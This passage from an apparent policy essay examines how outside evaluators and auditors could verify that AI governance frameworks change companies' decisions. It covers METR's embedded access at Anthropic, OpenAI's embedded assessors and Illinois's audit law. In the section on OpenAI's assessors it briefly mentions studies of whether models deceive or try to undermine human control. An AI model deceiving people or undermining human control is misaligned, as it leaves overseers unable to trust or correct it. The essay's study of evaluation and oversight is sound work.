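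A company that wanted to look strict could register a hopeless idea and then refuse it. This is a serious risk because organisations using the framework would have more reason to do this than those still waiting to use it, which would exaggerate the framework's effect. Recording each project's budget and staff time at registration would make such cases easier to spot. The organisers should report separately on projects that already had funding, and shouldn't rank companies by how often they refuse projects.

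### Ideas that nobody registers

The hardest objection to answer is that the framework may deter people from proposing bad projects at all, which could make a successful framework look weak. Suppose each group thinks of 100 ideas, and the group using the framework would change 40 of them, while the other group would change 20. If staff using the framework drop 20 of those 40 before registering them, the log will contain 80 projects from their group, of which 20, or 25%, were changed. The measured rise is then five percentage points, when the true effect is 20.

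Comparing the kinds of ideas that the two groups register is a partial check. If the framework group registers fewer risky ideas, the framework may be deterring them, or staff may be hiding projects or describing them as something other than AI. Comparing the register with purchasing records would reveal some of the hidden or mislabelled projects, but not tools that employees built without buying anything. Asking staff in both groups anonymously about ideas they dropped would also help.

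### What METR can check inside Anthropic

Outside scorers would need access to internal records, and some AI companies have begun to grant it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. The six METR employees have company equipment and can use much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions in predefined categories and decides what belongs in those categories.

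These terms are better than the earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions.

An outside scorer in a pilot would compare an organisation's account of a decision with its records. METR did similar work for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), examining a private version of the report and other internal data. It agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but publicly disagreed with the company about its own early warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly crossed.

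Readers still have to trust METR for much of this. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A UK parliamentary committee asked for the full version. White (2026) refused on Anthropic's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying the information could help other developers and accepting that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title and requested a confidential copy by 11 December. Totals of stopped and changed projects would be much easier to release than that evidence.

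METR could probably verify that Anthropic had delayed or altered a model, if its access includes the earlier plans, but it can't make Anthropic do either. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't truly independent and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A scorer doesn't need the power to refuse projects, but it does need to know that it won't lose access for reporting an awkward finding. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators and their independence.

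### What OpenAI's assessors can check

OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Their work mostly concerns whether models misbehave and whether anyone would notice, not whether a principle changed a product. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine human control.

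Some of Apollo's evidence could reveal changed decisions, because OpenAI is giving it records of interventions in training. But people often explain the reasons for a decision only in conversation. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a researcher's complaint that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, which might contain the real argument about a delayed launch. OpenAI told NPR that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

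Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week study of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. Transluce will publish which requests for access OpenAI declined, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That rule would exclude a model that OpenAI had decided not to release, so the published results would again be limited to released models. The complete findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could at least learn about an unreleased model.

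Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying", because companies don't make standardised claims about safety that could be cleanly confirmed or refuted. But Cotra also mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety, which an assessor with the original training schedule could check. A claim such as "we registered 60 projects and stopped four" would be even easier to check.

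### What audits in Illinois might check

On 6 July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on advanced AI that was modelled on similar bills in California and New York (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). It requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo annual independent audits of their safety practices, according to *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026), which described the bill before it was signed. The audits start in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

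Auditors would investigate safety protocols and legal compliance much as accounting firms examine accounts, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. An auditor might be able to confirm that a developer kept a promise to hold back any model above a certain level of risk. But a legal duty now backs the audit, which would make it harder to show that the developer would have kept the promise voluntarily. An audit of a large AI developer also wouldn't cover a bank that uses software to score loans.

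Much depends on who scores the projects. A Chicago Tribune column, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), argues that the state's audit law relies on a profession that doesn't exist yet. Scoring projects for a pilot would be useful practice for that profession.
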